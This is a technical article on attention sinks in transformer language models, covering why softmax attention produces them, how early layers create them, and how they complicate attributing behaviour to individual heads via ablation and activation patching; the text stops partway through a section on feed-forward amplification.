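# Attention sinks in transformer language models and how they distort the attribution of behaviour to attention heads

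## Attention heads, attention sinks and head attribution

Transformers, the neural networks behind most large language models, use attention to carry information from one position in a text to another. Each layer does this with many small units called attention heads, which run in parallel. An attention sink is a token that draws a large share of attention from many later tokens, regardless of its meaning. In language models it is most often the first token of the text. Researchers who want to explain a particular behaviour of a model often ask which heads cause it. Sinks make that question harder to answer because a head can place nine tenths of its attention on a token that has nothing to do with the behaviour.

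### Tokens, the residual stream and heads

A language model works on tokens, which are words, pieces of words and punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. Many models place a special marker, the beginning-of-sequence (BOS) token, before the text. A lookup table turns each token into a vector called an embedding, typically several thousand numbers long, which a stack of layers then updates. Every layer contains an attention block, which moves information between positions, and a feed-forward block, which processes each position on its own. Each block adds its output to the existing vector, so the vector at any depth is the original embedding plus the output of every block so far. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running sum the residual stream. After the last layer, an unembedding matrix converts the vector at each position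 into logits, one score for every token in the vocabulary, which determine the model's probabilities for the next token.

Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, set out the equations for Llama, Meta's family of open-weight models, whose design strongly influenced later families such as Qwen and Mistral. What follows is a simplified form that leaves out the encoding of position. Let $x_i$ be the residual stream at position $i$ after normalisation, which rescales the vector to a standard length. Each head multiplies $x_i$ by three learned matrices to obtain a query $q_i = W_Q x_i$, a key $k_i = W_K x_i$ and a value $v_i = W_V x_i$. It then compares the query at position $i$ with the key at every position $j$ up to and including $i$, and the softmax function turns the resulting scores into attention weights:

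$$A_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d})}{\sum_{l \le i} \exp(q_i \cdot k_l / \sqrt{d})}$$

Here $d$ is the number of entries in a query. A causal mask keeps later positions out of the sum. Every weight lies between 0 and 1, and the weights that belong to one query sum to exactly 1. The head averages the value vectors with these weights, and an output matrix projects the average back to the size of the residual stream:

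$$r_i = \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij}\, v_j, \qquad o_i = W_O\, r_i$$

The layer adds the vectors $o_i$ of all its heads to the residual stream. Elhage and colleagues point out that the heads of one layer therefore work independently, which is why it makes sense to consider a single head on its own.

Large models have many attention heads. The 109-billion-parameter model in *MiniMax Sparse Attention* (2026) has 2,624, with 64 query heads in each of its 41 layers. Each layer has only four sets of keys and values, an arrangement that saves memory and is common in recent models. Each group of 16 heads therefore shares the same value vectors, but every head has its own queries and output matrix.

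### Sink weight and sink score

Take the tokens BOS, "The", "cat" and "sat", and an invented head whose value vectors have just two entries. The query comes from "sat".

| Token | Score | Exponential | Weight | Value | Weight × value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BOS | 5 | 148.4 | 0.920 | (0.1, 0) | (0.092, 0) |
| The | 1 | 2.7 | 0.017 | (1, 0) | (0.017, 0) |
| cat | 2 | 7.4 | 0.046 | (0, 4) | (0, 0.183) |
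| sat | 1 | 2.7 | 0.017 | (1, 1) | (0.017, 0.017) |

The exponentials sum to about 161.2, and each weight is one exponential divided by that sum. The head's sink weight for this query, the share of attention on the BOS token, is 0.92. Adding up the last column gives the average $r$ = (0.126, 0.200). "Cat" has under 5 percent of the attention but contributes a vector twice as long as the BOS token's, because its value is much larger. If the BOS token had the value (3, 0), its term would be (2.76, 0), far larger than the other terms, with the same attention weights.

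A head's sink score is its sink weight averaged over queries and texts. Gu, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models*, compute it for a text of $T$ tokens as

$$\alpha = \frac{1}{T} \sum_{i=1}^{T} A_{i1}$$

Suppose the sink weights for the four queries in the toy example are 1, 0.90, 0.70 and 0.92. The score is their mean, 0.88. The first weight is always 1 because the first token can attend only to itself, so the score for a text of $T$ tokens is at least $1/T$, which is 0.25 for four tokens and about 0.016 for 64.

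Gu and colleagues describe a whole model by the percentage of its heads whose score exceeds a threshold $\epsilon$. They use a threshold of 0.3 and texts of 64 tokens, and they acknowledge that they have no principled basis for choosing the threshold. The percentage also tends to fall as texts get longer, so two percentages are comparable only if the threshold and the text length match. A head above the threshold is called a sink head. The label describes only where the head's attention goes on the texts studied, not whether the head matters.

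*Attention Sink in Transformers* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 200 studies, counts a token as a sink only if it receives far more attention than its meaning or its use for the task would warrant. Gu and colleagues tested the role of meaning by feeding models sequences of random tokens. In LLaMA3-8B, 91 percent of heads still passed the sink threshold for the first token, compared with 99 percent on natural text.

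### How researchers noticed the pattern

BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, predicts hidden words and has no causal mask, so each token can attend to tokens on both sides. Its input contains a special separator token at the end of each passage. In *What Does BERT Look At?*, Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues (2019) recorded the attention of all 144 heads in the base version on 1,000 segments of Wikipedia, most of them 128 tokens long. The separator occurs twice in a segment, so it would receive about 1/64 of the attention if attention were spread evenly, but it received more than half in layers 6 to 10.

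When the query comes from the separator, heads put over 90 percent of their attention on the two separators. Clark and colleagues took this as evidence against the idea that the separator collects a summary of the passage for other heads to use, since that would require broad attention over the text. They proposed instead that attention to the separator works as a "no-op", which a head uses when its function does not apply. For example, one head links direct objects to their verbs with 86.8 percent accuracy, compared with 40 percent for the best guess from word distance alone, and for words that are not nouns it attends mostly to the separator. They also computed the gradient of BERT's training loss with respect to each attention weight. From layer 5 onward the gradient for attention to the separator was very small, which fits the proposal, although it measures only the effect of slight changes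 in attention, not the effect of removing the separator.

The name "attention sink" came four years later, from work on long conversations. While a model generates text, it stores the keys and values of earlier tokens in a cache that grows with every token. One way to limit the cache is to keep only the most recent entries. Xiao, Tian and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks*, tried this on Llama-2-13B with a cache of 1,024 tokens and a book of 65,000 tokens. Perplexity, which is lower the better a model predicts the text, was 5,158. When they kept the first four tokens together with the latest 1,020, it dropped to 5.40. Replacing those first four tokens with line breaks gave 5.60, so the wording of the opening hardly mattered. Xiao and colleagues called these initial tokens attention sinks and traced them to the rule that softmax weights must sum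 to one.

The damage varied considerably between models. With somewhat larger caches, perplexity without the first tokens was 3,360 for Llama-2-7B but only 17.9 for Falcon-7B. Restoring four of those tokens lowered it to 9.6 and 12.1, respectively. Such a collapse is also weak evidence about any single head, because deleting the sink removes the largest term from the softmax denominator in a great many heads at once, which sharply raises the weights on all remaining tokens. The experiment shows that the model depends on the sink, but not which heads need it or what they need it for.

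Most attention heads have sinks in the open models that interpretability researchers use most. In *What Makes Position Zero Special?*, Peng, Li and colleagues (2026) applied the metric of Gu and colleagues at the same threshold, with a BOS token before the text. They found sinks in 93.7 percent of heads in Llama-3.1-8B, 96.1 percent in Llama-3.2-3B and 87.5 percent in Mistral-7B-v0.3. The average share of attention on the first token is a different measure and gives lower numbers. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) cites an earlier measurement of 46.7 percent across a 15-billion-parameter model, with 83 percent in the layer where it was highest. The paper's own, much smaller model averaged 31.6 percent over three training runs that differed only in their random seed. The individual runs gave 45.5, 8.9 and 40.5 percent, so the same training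 recipe does not always produce a strong sink.

These models are no longer at the frontier. *The Evolution of Attention in Large Language Models* (2026) compares eleven of the strongest open-weight models as of September 2026 and finds that many combine attention with sparser or recurrent mechanisms, but all retain some explicit attention to individual tokens. It compares the models' designs and does not count sinks.

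### Methods of head attribution

Head attribution is any method that assigns individual heads a share of the responsibility for a model's behaviour. The oldest method is to read the attention weights. If a head attends from a pronoun to a name, for example, researchers assume that it helps resolve the pronoun. Kadem and Zheng (2026), in *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*, describe how this practice lost credibility after 2019, when several studies found that very different attention patterns could produce the same predictions and that heavily attended tokens were often dispensable. Researchers still use attention maps to suggest hypotheses.

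Direct logit attribution measures how much a head's output adds directly to the logit of a given token $t$. Because the residual stream is a sum, one can calculate this by multiplying the head's output $o_i$ by the unembedding matrix $W_U$ and taking the entry for $t$, $(W_U o_i)_t$, as long as the final normalisation is held fixed. Elhage and colleagues plotted this quantity for their heads as the "logit effect". It doesn't include the effects a head's output has through later layers.

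Ablation replaces a head's output with something uninformative and measures how far the behaviour degrades. Zero ablation inserts zeros. Mean ablation inserts the head's average output over a dataset. In *How to use and interpret activation patching*, Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) consider mean ablation slightly better founded than zero ablation because zero is not inherently a neutral value. Resample ablation inserts the head's output on another input.

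Activation patching copies an activation from a run on one prompt into a run on another and measures the change in the output. In one example, Heimersheim and Nanda use the prompts "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in" and measure how far the logits move between "Rome" and "Paris". Copying an activation from a run that produces the behaviour into one that lacks it tests whether the activation is enough to restore the behaviour. Copying in the other direction, which is resample ablation, tests whether the behaviour depends on the activation. A component whose activation is the same on both prompts will show no effect, however much the answer depends on it. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, call the technique standard for locating important components, and report that the choice of metric and corrupted prompt can change which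 components it identifies. To test single heads, *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (2026) swaps activations just before the output matrix, where heads that share keys and values still have separate vectors.

Patching every head takes one run per head. Gradient methods such as attribution patching estimate the effects of all heads from one run on each prompt and one backward pass. The estimate for a head is $(a' - a) \cdot \partial m / \partial a$, where $a$ is the head's activation in the run under study, $a'$ is its activation on the other prompt and $m$ is the measure of behaviour. The formula treats the model as linear between $a$ and $a'$, so it is least reliable when patching changes the activation a lot.

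### What a sink head may be doing

A head that places 95 percent of its attention on the BOS token across a set of test prompts may be idle. It writes almost nothing if its value vector for the BOS token (the sink value) is close to zero and the remaining 5 percent of its attention brings in little.

If a sink's value vector is sizeable, a head that attends mostly to the sink adds nearly the same vector at each position. Later layers may rely on that vector even though it carries no information about the particular text. Both small and sizeable sink value vectors occur in trained networks, at least in those that process images. *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks* (2026) sorts the sinks of vision transformers by the length of their value vectors relative to the average of the other tokens in the same head. It finds some at or below a fifth of that average and others at half of it or more.

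The head may instead have a function that the test prompts never trigger. Elhage and colleagues describe induction heads, which search the context for an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy whatever followed it. On prompts without repetition, these heads attend to the first token and do nothing, like any other sink head.

An attention map looks the same in all three cases. Zero ablation removes the constant vector along with any information about the text in the head's output, so a head can score as important for a behaviour even if it contributes nothing specific to it. If an induction head attends mainly to the sink on two prompts, patching between them will show no effect, and the head will wrongly appear to be idle in general.

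## Why softmax attention produces sinks

Sinks form in standard language models during ordinary training, without anyone designing them in. They appear in models that differ widely in size and architecture, which suggests that models benefit from them. According to the most common explanation, a sink gives a head a harmless place to put attention it doesn't need. A newer explanation holds that sinks keep the representations of different tokens from becoming too similar. Experiments support both explanations, but recent training runs raise doubts about whether language models need sinks.

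### Weights that must sum to one

Many heads are useful only when some condition holds. *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (Barbero, Arroyo et al., 2025) examines one such head in the first layer of Google's open-weight Gemma 7B. If the previous token is an apostrophe, the head attends sharply to it. Otherwise, it attends to the BOS token. At most positions, then, the head would ideally write nothing.

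The softmax makes it difficult for a head to output almost nothing. A head's attention weights depend only on the differences between its scores. Subtracting 10 from every score divides each exponential and their sum by the same number, so the weights do not change. Low scores for every token therefore do not switch the head off. Its weights still sum to one, so its average of the value vectors is close to zero only if most of the weight falls on tokens with very small value vectors, or if larger ones cancel out.

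With the BOS token in place, the invented head from the previous section had an output of (0.126, 0.200) before projection. Without it, the scores of 1, 2 and 1 for "The", "cat" and "sat" give weights of 0.21, 0.58 and 0.21, and the output becomes (0.42, 2.52). That is about eleven times as long, although the words' scores and values have not changed. A token with a high score and a small value takes the weight that would otherwise go to the words.

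Su and colleagues describe the sum-to-one rule as a widely discussed explanation of sinks. That argument alone shows only that a harmless target for attention would be useful, not that training produces sinks for this reason or that the target has to be the first token.

### Training with and without the constraint

Gu and colleagues tested both points by training small Llama-style models and changing one factor at a time. Their default model had 10 layers of 8 heads and about 60 million parameters, excluding embeddings. They trained it on 5 billion tokens over 20,000 steps, and sinks appeared between steps 1,000 and 2,000. By the end of training, 18.18 percent of heads exceeded the 0.3 threshold for attention to the first token.

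They then replaced the softmax with a sigmoid, which turns each score into a number between 0 and 1 independently of the other scores. A head with sigmoid attention can give every token a weight near zero. In a control version, they divided the sigmoid weights by their sum, which restores the constraint that the weights sum to 1.

| Parameters | Attention | Heads with a sink | Validation loss |
|---|---|---|---|
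| 60 million | Softmax | 18.18% | 3.73 |
| 60 million | Sigmoid, normalised | 30.24% | 3.74 |
| 60 million | Sigmoid, not normalised | 0.44% | 3.70 |
| 1 billion | Softmax | 45.11% | 3.07 |
| 1 billion | Sigmoid, not normalised | 2.46% | 3.10 |

The control rules out the exponential function in the softmax as the cause of sinks, since normalised sigmoid attention produced even more of them. Unnormalised attention weights have no fixed total, so Gu and colleagues divided them by their sum before applying the metric. The two figures for unnormalised attention therefore measure how a head distributes its attention, but not the total amount.

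Sinks also depend on more than normalisation. In another variant that allowed negative attention weights, only 0.19 percent of heads had sinks, even with a form of normalisation in place. Positive and negative weights can cancel, so such a head can write nothing without using a sink. Gu and colleagues conclude only that sinks arise at least partly because softmax weights depend on one another.

Gu and colleagues gave each head an extra slot to attend to, with a learned key and a value fixed at zero. The sinks moved there completely, with 73.34 percent of heads passing the threshold for the slot and none for the first token, while the loss barely changed (3.72). They then gave the slot a fixed non-zero value. With a value vector of length 5, the share of heads with a sink on the slot fell to 44.43 percent. With a length of 20, it fell to 1.51 percent, and 25.88 percent of heads again had their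 sink on the first token. The slot could attract attention as easily as before, but attending to it now added a large vector to the head's output. Training evidently favours a target that adds little to the output, as the sum-to-one account predicts.

Sinks can also form on tokens other than the first. When Gu and colleagues replaced the first token of every training text with a random one, the sink stayed in the first position and grew stronger, at 27.03 percent of heads. When they randomised the first two tokens, it moved mostly to the second (14.08 percent, against 1.98 percent for the first). When they placed one fixed token in the second or third position of every training text, the sink formed on that token.

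Sinks also depend on how a model is trained. Cutting the amount of training text far enough, while keeping the number of steps the same, made them disappear. Weight decay, a penalty on large parameters, had a less regular effect. Raising it from 0.1 to 0.5 increased the share of sink heads from 18.18 to 41.08 percent, but at 5.0 the model learned poorly and had almost no sinks. Models thus learn sinks under conditions that allow them to learn well. However, nearly all of this evidence comes from models of 60 million parameters, and only the comparison of softmax with sigmoid attention extends to a billion.

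### A proof for trigger-conditional tasks

Experiments of this kind cannot rule out that some other training recipe would yield a softmax model without sinks. *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (Ran-Milo, 2026) presents a task that no softmax model of a certain kind can solve without a sink, regardless of how it is trained.

The task is a stripped-down version of what the apostrophe head does. An input consists of $L$ vectors, of which the first is a BOS token. One other position, $j$, chosen at random, holds a trigger. Each vector has three entries that mark it as BOS, trigger or ordinary, and at least two further entries for its content. The content of the BOS token is zero, and all other content is random. At the trigger, the model must output the mean of all tokens so far, leaving out BOS:

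$$y_j = \frac{1}{j-1} \sum_{k=2}^{j} x_k$$

It must output the zero vector at every other position. Ran-Milo measures the error as the largest distance between output and target over all possible inputs and positions.

The main theorem concerns a model with a single layer and a single head. For any small numbers $\epsilon$ and $\delta$, there is an error level $\eta > 0$ such that every softmax model with a worst-case error of at most $\eta$ satisfies

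$$A_{i1} \ge 1 - \epsilon \quad \text{for all } i \neq j$$

with probability at least $1 - \delta$ over the inputs. In words, a model that solves the task almost perfectly must put almost all of its attention on the BOS token wherever it should write nothing. Its output there has to be close to zero, so the BOS token's value, after the output matrix, must be close to zero as well.

The proof works by contradiction. Suppose the model's error is small, but at some position where the correct output is zero, it puts a fixed share of its attention on an ordinary token. Removing other tokens from the text can only raise that share, and removing enough of them leaves almost nothing to cancel the token's contribution. The token's value must therefore be close to zero. The same reasoning applies to a range of tokens, including pairs that differ in only one content entry. If such a token comes before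 a trigger, the correct output depends on that entry. But the value matrix maps both tokens in the pair to nearly zero, so the model cannot reproduce the difference, and its error cannot be small.

With several layers, the guarantee is much weaker. At least one layer must put nearly all of its attention on the BOS token at one or more non-trigger positions. The theorem doesn't specify which layer, and the others may have no sink. Ran-Milo also constructs a model that solves the task exactly with no attention to BOS at the non-trigger positions. This model uses ReLU attention, which sets negative scores to zero and doesn't force the weights to sum to one.

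Small trained models behaved as the theorems predict. On sequences of 16 tokens, a one-head softmax model put nearly all its attention on the BOS token at every non-trigger position, while the ReLU version put almost none there. In a softmax model with four layers and four heads per layer, every layer had at least one strong sink, but one head in the last layer hardly attended to BOS.

These theorems may not fully carry over to language models, because they assume one head per layer and leave out the residual stream and the feed-forward blocks, although the experiments with several layers include residual connections and more than one head. The theorems also require an output of zero, to any desired precision. A real head can write a small or constant vector if this doesn't disrupt later layers, and other heads in its layer can cancel what it writes. The proof gives a good reason to expect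 a sink in a softmax head that is active only when a trigger is present, and Ran-Milo cites such a head in Llama-2-7B, which is active on code and dormant on Wikipedia text. But the proof doesn't explain why more than 90 percent of heads in some models have sinks.

### Keeping tokens distinct

Barbero and colleagues offer an explanation that concerns the whole network. A model needs attention to mix information between positions, but too much mixing makes the vectors at different positions increasingly alike. Lee (2025), in *Understanding the Failure Modes of Transformers*, compares this effect to dollops of paint under a brush, which first form swirls and eventually turn into a single colour. Barbero and colleagues call the effect over-mixing and distinguish two forms. In rank collapse, the vectors at all positions approach their common average as depth increases. In representational collapse,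 the vectors at the last two positions become nearly identical when a long text ends in a repeated token.

Residual connections slow the process because each position keeps its own vector and only adds to it. Selective attention slows it too, but according to results Lee reports for graph attention networks, a related architecture, selective attention cannot stop the process entirely, partly because a softmax never gives any position a weight of exactly zero.

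To measure mixing, Barbero and colleagues ask how much the final vector at position $j$ changes if one slightly alters the input at an earlier position $i$. Let $z_i^{(0)}$ be the vector that enters the first layer at position $i$, and $z_j^{(L)}$ the vector that leaves layer $L$ at position $j$. They derive an upper bound on the sensitivity of one to the other:

$$\left\lVert \frac{\partial z_j^{(L)}}{\partial z_i^{(0)}} \right\rVert \le C^L \sum_{k_1, \dots, k_{L-1}} \bar A^{(L)}_{j k_{L-1}} \cdots \bar A^{(2)}_{k_2 k_1} \bar A^{(1)}_{k_1 i}$$

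The constant $C$ limits how strongly any single layer can amplify a change. $\bar A^{(\ell)}_{ab}$ is the combined attention from position $a$ to position $b$ across all heads of layer $\ell$, plus a constant for the residual connection when $a = b$. Each term of the sum corresponds to one route by which a change can travel from $i$ to $j$, moving to a later position or staying in place at each layer. A route's strength is the product of the $\bar A$ values along it, and the bound adds up the strengths of all routes.

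A sink weakens nearly all of these routes. If every head goes from no sink to a sink weight of 0.9, and the other weights keep their proportions, each of those other weights falls to a tenth of its former size. A route with three moves between different positions then has a thousandth of its former strength. The first token is well suited to being the sink because it attends only to itself, so attention to it cannot pass on a change made anywhere else in the text.

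The bound has two weaknesses as an argument for sinks. It treats the attention weights as fixed, although changing the input also changes the queries and keys. Lowering the upper limit on sensitivity also doesn't guarantee that sensitivity itself falls. Nor is low sensitivity always good. Lee uses the same kind of quantity to diagnose the opposite fault in graph networks, where information from distant positions fails to get through. A model needs an intermediate amount of mixing, and the bound doesn't determine how much.

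Barbero and colleagues also tested the idea on Gemma 7B. They changed "greatest" to "best" in a paragraph about Shakespeare and tracked how far the change spread through the vectors at other positions. It spread considerably more without the BOS token, and attention in the heads they inspected became more even. This fits the theory, but the test used a single pair of prompts, and leaving out the BOS token may disturb the model in other ways.

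Training runs from the same paper show how large such a disturbance can be. The models had about 120 million parameters and were trained on 30 billion tokens, some with a BOS token at the start of every training text. A model trained with the BOS token had a sink metric of 90.84 percent and a loss of 2.69 when the token was present at test time. Without it, the sink metric fell to 0.05 percent and the loss rose to 7.56, equivalent to a rise in perplexity from about 15 to about 1,900. A model trained without a BOS token formed its sink on whatever token came first, with a sink metric of 65.15 percent and a loss of 2.70.

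The collapse shows that a model trained with a constant first token comes to rely on it. It is weaker evidence that sinks prevent over-mixing, because the model was never trained on text without the BOS token, and the loss alone doesn't distinguish too much mixing from any other malfunction. The two intact models are more informative on that point, since one had far more sink heads than the other, yet their losses differed by only 0.01. The collapse also matters for head attribution, because a researcher who forgets to include the BOS token when studying a model trained this way is observing heads in a state that they never reach in normal use.

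### Model size and training context

If sinks control mixing, deeper models and models trained on longer texts should have more of them, because depth and text length both add routes along which information can spread. Barbero and colleagues checked the first prediction on the Llama 3.1 family, with a stricter threshold of 0.8. The share of sink heads was 46.0 percent in the 8-billion-parameter model (32 layers), 73.5 percent in the 70-billion model (80 layers) and 78.3 percent in the 405-billion model (126 layers). The models also differ in their number of heads and in much else, so the trend does not show that depth is the cause. Gu and colleagues compared models of different sizes within five families and found that sinks clearly increased with size only in Pythia. Even the smallest Pythia model, with 14 million parameters, had sinks.

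To test the second prediction, Barbero and colleagues trained 120-million-parameter models on 5 billion tokens each, varying only the length of the training texts. Sinks were almost absent at 128 tokens, became more common as the texts got longer, and then levelled off. The models reached similar losses. Similarly, Gu and colleagues limited each token's attention to a window of recent tokens and found that no sinks formed when the window was small enough.

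Much larger models give a different picture. Sun and colleagues trained Llama-style models with 7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens. Their sink ratio counts a head if any position in the first half of a 64-token text receives more than 0.3 of the attention on average, so it isn't quite the metric of Gu and colleagues. They varied which positions in a training text counted towards the loss:

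| Positions counted in the loss | Sink ratio | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 256 | 42.1% | 12.4 |
| 1 to 1,024 | 46.3% | 10.6 |
| 1 to 4,096 | 46.0% | 10.1 |
| 1,024 to 4,096 | 13.0% | 10.1 |
| 1,024 to 5,120 | 8.0% | 10.1 |
| 2,048 to 4,096 | 1.2% | 10.6 |
| 2,048 to 6,144 | 5.8% | 10.0 |

As long as the loss included early positions, the maximum length made little difference. When the loss covered only predictions with a long context, most sinks disappeared. Sun and colleagues conclude that sinks arise mainly from learning to predict from short contexts. In their view, a sink lets a head reduce the influence of distant tokens when they don't help, which biases the head towards nearby ones. They report that, apart from the sink, sink heads attend mostly to tokens close to the query.

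Adding a sink divides the attention weights of all other tokens by the same factor. This can reduce the total amount that a head brings in from the text, but it doesn't change the ratio between the weights of a near token and a distant one, so any preference for near tokens has to come from the scores.

The experiment is also limited because Sun and colleagues measured the sink ratio on texts of 64 tokens. The models in the last four rows received no direct training on predictions that early in a text, so their attention there may not reflect what they do thousands of tokens later. The largest activation in the model trained on positions 1,024 to 4,096 was also about ten times the baseline's. Such massive activations, extremely large entries in a few dimensions of a token's vector, normally accompany sinks, so this model may have kept part of the mechanism that produces sinks.

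### Head dimension

Sun and colleagues found that the strongest architectural influence on sinks was the head dimension, the number of entries in a query or key. With 32 heads per layer, raising it from 8 to 128 increased the sink ratio from 4.1 to 46.0 percent. Their explanation is that a sink's key must lie close to most queries but far from the keys of ordinary tokens, which is difficult in a space with few dimensions. The next section describes how early layers produce such a key.

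But larger heads also make a better model, and better models tend to have more sinks. Perplexity fell from 11.3 to 10.1 over the same range of head sizes. When Sun and colleagues doubled their baseline's training data, perplexity fell to 9.5 and the sink ratio rose to 63.3 percent. They regard the sink ratio as a rough indicator of how well training has gone.

Their other runs suggest that head dimension affects sinks apart from its effect on model quality. A model with full-sized heads, trained with too low a learning rate, had a worse perplexity (11.8) than the model with 8-dimensional heads, but its sink ratio was 18.6 percent. The researchers also varied the number of heads while keeping the total size of the attention layer constant. The sink ratio was 11.0 percent with 512 heads of dimension 8 and 52.1 percent with 16 heads of dimension 256.

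### Whether models need sinks

The two explanations are largely compatible. A head that writes nothing also mixes nothing, so limited mixing across the network could be the combined effect of many inactive heads. Sun and colleagues describe sinks as a substitute for a gate, a component that scales a head's output up or down depending on the input, which fits both explanations. It also affects how to read an attention map. If a head's sink weight is 0.95 on one prompt and 0.20 on another, the weight left for all other tokens has risen from 0.05 to 0.80, sixteen times as much. That change may produce the behaviour under study, even though the sink token carries no information about the text.

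The sources disagree about whether sinks are necessary, partly because they use "necessary" for different claims. Ran-Milo's theorem is about softmax attention and a task that requires no output at most positions. Models with sigmoid attention or gates have few or no sinks, but they don't contradict the theorem because they use a different attention mechanism. A softmax model with a sink ratio of 5.8 percent doesn't contradict it either, since the multi-layer version requires only one sink somewhere. The zero-valued slot of Gu and colleagues narrows the claim further, because it shows that a softmax head with nothing to retrieve must put its attention somewhere, but not necessarily on a token.

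Barbero and colleagues go further and argue that sinks are necessary for learning from long contexts. The results of Sun and colleagues count against this. When they trained a model only on predictions with at least a thousand tokens of context, the sink ratio dropped from 46.0 to 13.0 percent and perplexity stayed at 10.1. However, the view that short contexts cause sinks does not explain why sinks are nearly absent at 128 tokens, although Sun and colleagues tested nothing shorter than 256 tokens and used models almost sixty times as large. Measuring sinks at full text length in models trained only on long contexts would do much to settle the question.

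Sun and colleagues conclude that one can suppress sinks without measurable harm to language modelling, because perplexity held steady both in the long-context runs and in models with a gate on each head. Results from Gu and colleagues also support this, since loss in their billion-parameter models was only 0.03 higher with sigmoid attention. But perplexity and loss are averages over ordinary text, so a model could lose some robustness to small changes in a prompt, or some precision in heads that respond to rare triggers, without much effect on either measure. Gu and colleagues leave open whether sinks help on downstream tasks.

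## How the early layers turn one token into a sink

In most language models, the sink forms within the first few layers. In Llama-style models, the causal mask keeps information from other tokens out of the first token's vector. In response, an early feed-forward block adds very large numbers to a few entries of the vector, and normalisation then makes the vector nearly identical in every text. Many later heads have queries that match the key computed from this vector. GPT-2, an older model, produces the same attention pattern through a different mechanism.

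### A token that attends only to itself

Because all of the first token's attention goes to itself, the combined output of a layer's heads at that position is

$$o_1 = \Big(\sum_h W_O^{(h)} W_V^{(h)}\Big)\, x_1$$

where $h$ runs over the heads. Queries and keys play no part, and the matrix in brackets is the same for every text. At all other positions, the result depends on the tokens whose values each head averages.

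Peng and colleagues show with a simple model why averaging leaves a trace. Suppose all value vectors have length 1, and the product of any two different ones is $\alpha^2$ on average. A head with attention weights $p_j$ then has an output whose expected squared length is

$$\alpha^2 + (1 - \alpha^2) \sum_j p_j^2$$

If all the weight is on one token, the squared length is 1. If the weight is spread evenly over ten tokens and $\alpha^2$ is 0.5, the squared length is 0.55. Measurements in the first layer agree with this. In Llama-3.1-8B without a BOS token, the attention output has an average length of 0.87 at the first position, 0.82 at the second and 0.59 at the 65th.

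Length alone is a poor marker, though. In Llama-3.2-1B, the lengths at the first two positions are 1.04 and 1.03. Direction also matters, because the output at the first position points in a more consistent direction across texts than an average of varied values does. Peng and colleagues also cite an experiment in which increasing the variance of an arbitrary token's attention output turned the token into a sink, but scaling up the token's vector did not.

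In normal use, several other things set the first token apart. It is often the BOS token, and it always has the first position code. Kiya, Ohashi and colleagues (2026), in *It's Not RoPE that Creates Sinks*, separated these factors. Using the 0.3 threshold of Gu and colleagues, they measured the share of heads with a sink at a given position in 100 Wikipedia texts of 64 tokens. In one test, they swapped the BOS token with the 16th token:

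| Model | First position, normal | First position, after swap | 16th position, normal | 16th position, after swap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 93.2% | 91.8% | 0.0% | 76.0% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 98.8% | 88.6% | 0.0% | 43.1% |
| Mistral-7B-v0.3 | 98.3% | 16.8% | 0.0% | 63.8% |

The BOS token attracts attention wherever it stands, so its embedding contributes to the sink. In the two Llama models, the first position is also a sink, whichever token occupies it. Mistral depends much more on the BOS token. Peng and colleagues found the same difference. When they removed the BOS token, the share of sink heads fell from 87.5 to 1.9 percent in Mistral but only from 93.7 to 89.4 percent in Llama-3.1-8B. They attribute the difference to sliding-window attention, which limits each token to a window of recent ones. The BOS token leaves that window early in a long training text, so training is less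 likely to produce a sink based on position. This explanation is plausible, but the two model families also differ in other ways.

The small drop in Llama-3.1-8B's share of sink heads comes from the first two layers. From the third layer onward, the share is 95.4 percent with or without the BOS token. The averages that Peng and colleagues report imply that about 68 percent of heads in the first two layers have a sink when the BOS token is present, and almost none do when it is absent. Without the BOS token, the model needs two layers to turn whatever token comes first into a sink.

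Kiya and colleagues used texts without a BOS token to find out what makes the first position special. They first tested the effect of rotary position embedding (RoPE), which all the models in their study use. RoPE rotates queries and keys by an angle that depends on position. When they gave the first token's key the rotation of a random later position, the share of heads with a sink at the first token changed by less than 3 percentage points in four of five models. In the fifth, Mistral, the share rose from 3.4 to 15.3 percent. The test left the queries unchanged, so it does not rule out every effect of RoPE.

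They then forced the 16th token to attend only to itself, as the first token must:

| Model | Heads with a sink on the 16th token, normal | With forced self-attention |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 0.7% | 84.0% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.1% | 74.2% |
| Qwen2-7B | 0.0% | 50.9% |
| Pythia-1B | 0.0% | 47.0% |
| Mistral-7B-v0.3 | 3.7% | 15.1% |

The intervention changes only which tokens the 16th token can take information from, but in four of the models it made about half of all heads or more use the 16th token as a sink. It also produced massive activations at that token. Kiya and colleagues attribute the effect to the attention output being a single value vector, unmixed with others, rather than to the attention pattern.

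Repeating one token throughout a text tests this idea, because all positions then have the same value vector and averaging them changes nothing. In Llama-3.2-3B, massive activations appeared at every position of such texts, even though attention was spread out. But no head in any of the five models had a sink on the first token. A softmax responds to differences between scores, so a token cannot stand out if all the others are in the same state.

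Inserting one different token restored the contrast, because every position after it then mixed two kinds of value. The first token became a sink in 68 to 80 percent of heads in Llama-2-7B, 69 to 80 percent in Llama-3.2-3B and 42 to 55 percent in Qwen2-7B, depending on where the inserted token stood. When it stood third, the two identical tokens before it both had unmixed values, and attention appears to have split between them. In that case, 2 percent of heads in Llama-3.2-3B gave the first token more than half of their attention, compared with 67 percent when the different token stood second. The effect was weaker in Mistral (7 to 16 percent) and almost absent in Pythia (under 1 percent), so an unmixed value does not fully explain sinks in every model.

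### The feed-forward block as an amplifier

An unmixed attention output is only a slight peculiarity. Feed-forward blocks turn it into massive activations, which are hundreds or thousands of times larger than typical entries. Sun and colleagues worked out how this happens in Llama 2 7B. A feed-forward block of the Llama type multiplies its input $x$ by two matrices, passes one of the results through a function called SiLU, multiplies the two results entry by entry, and applies a third matrix:

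$$F(x) = W_{\text{down}}\big(\text{SiLU}(W_{\text{gate}}\, x) \odot (W_{\text{up}}\, x)\big)$$

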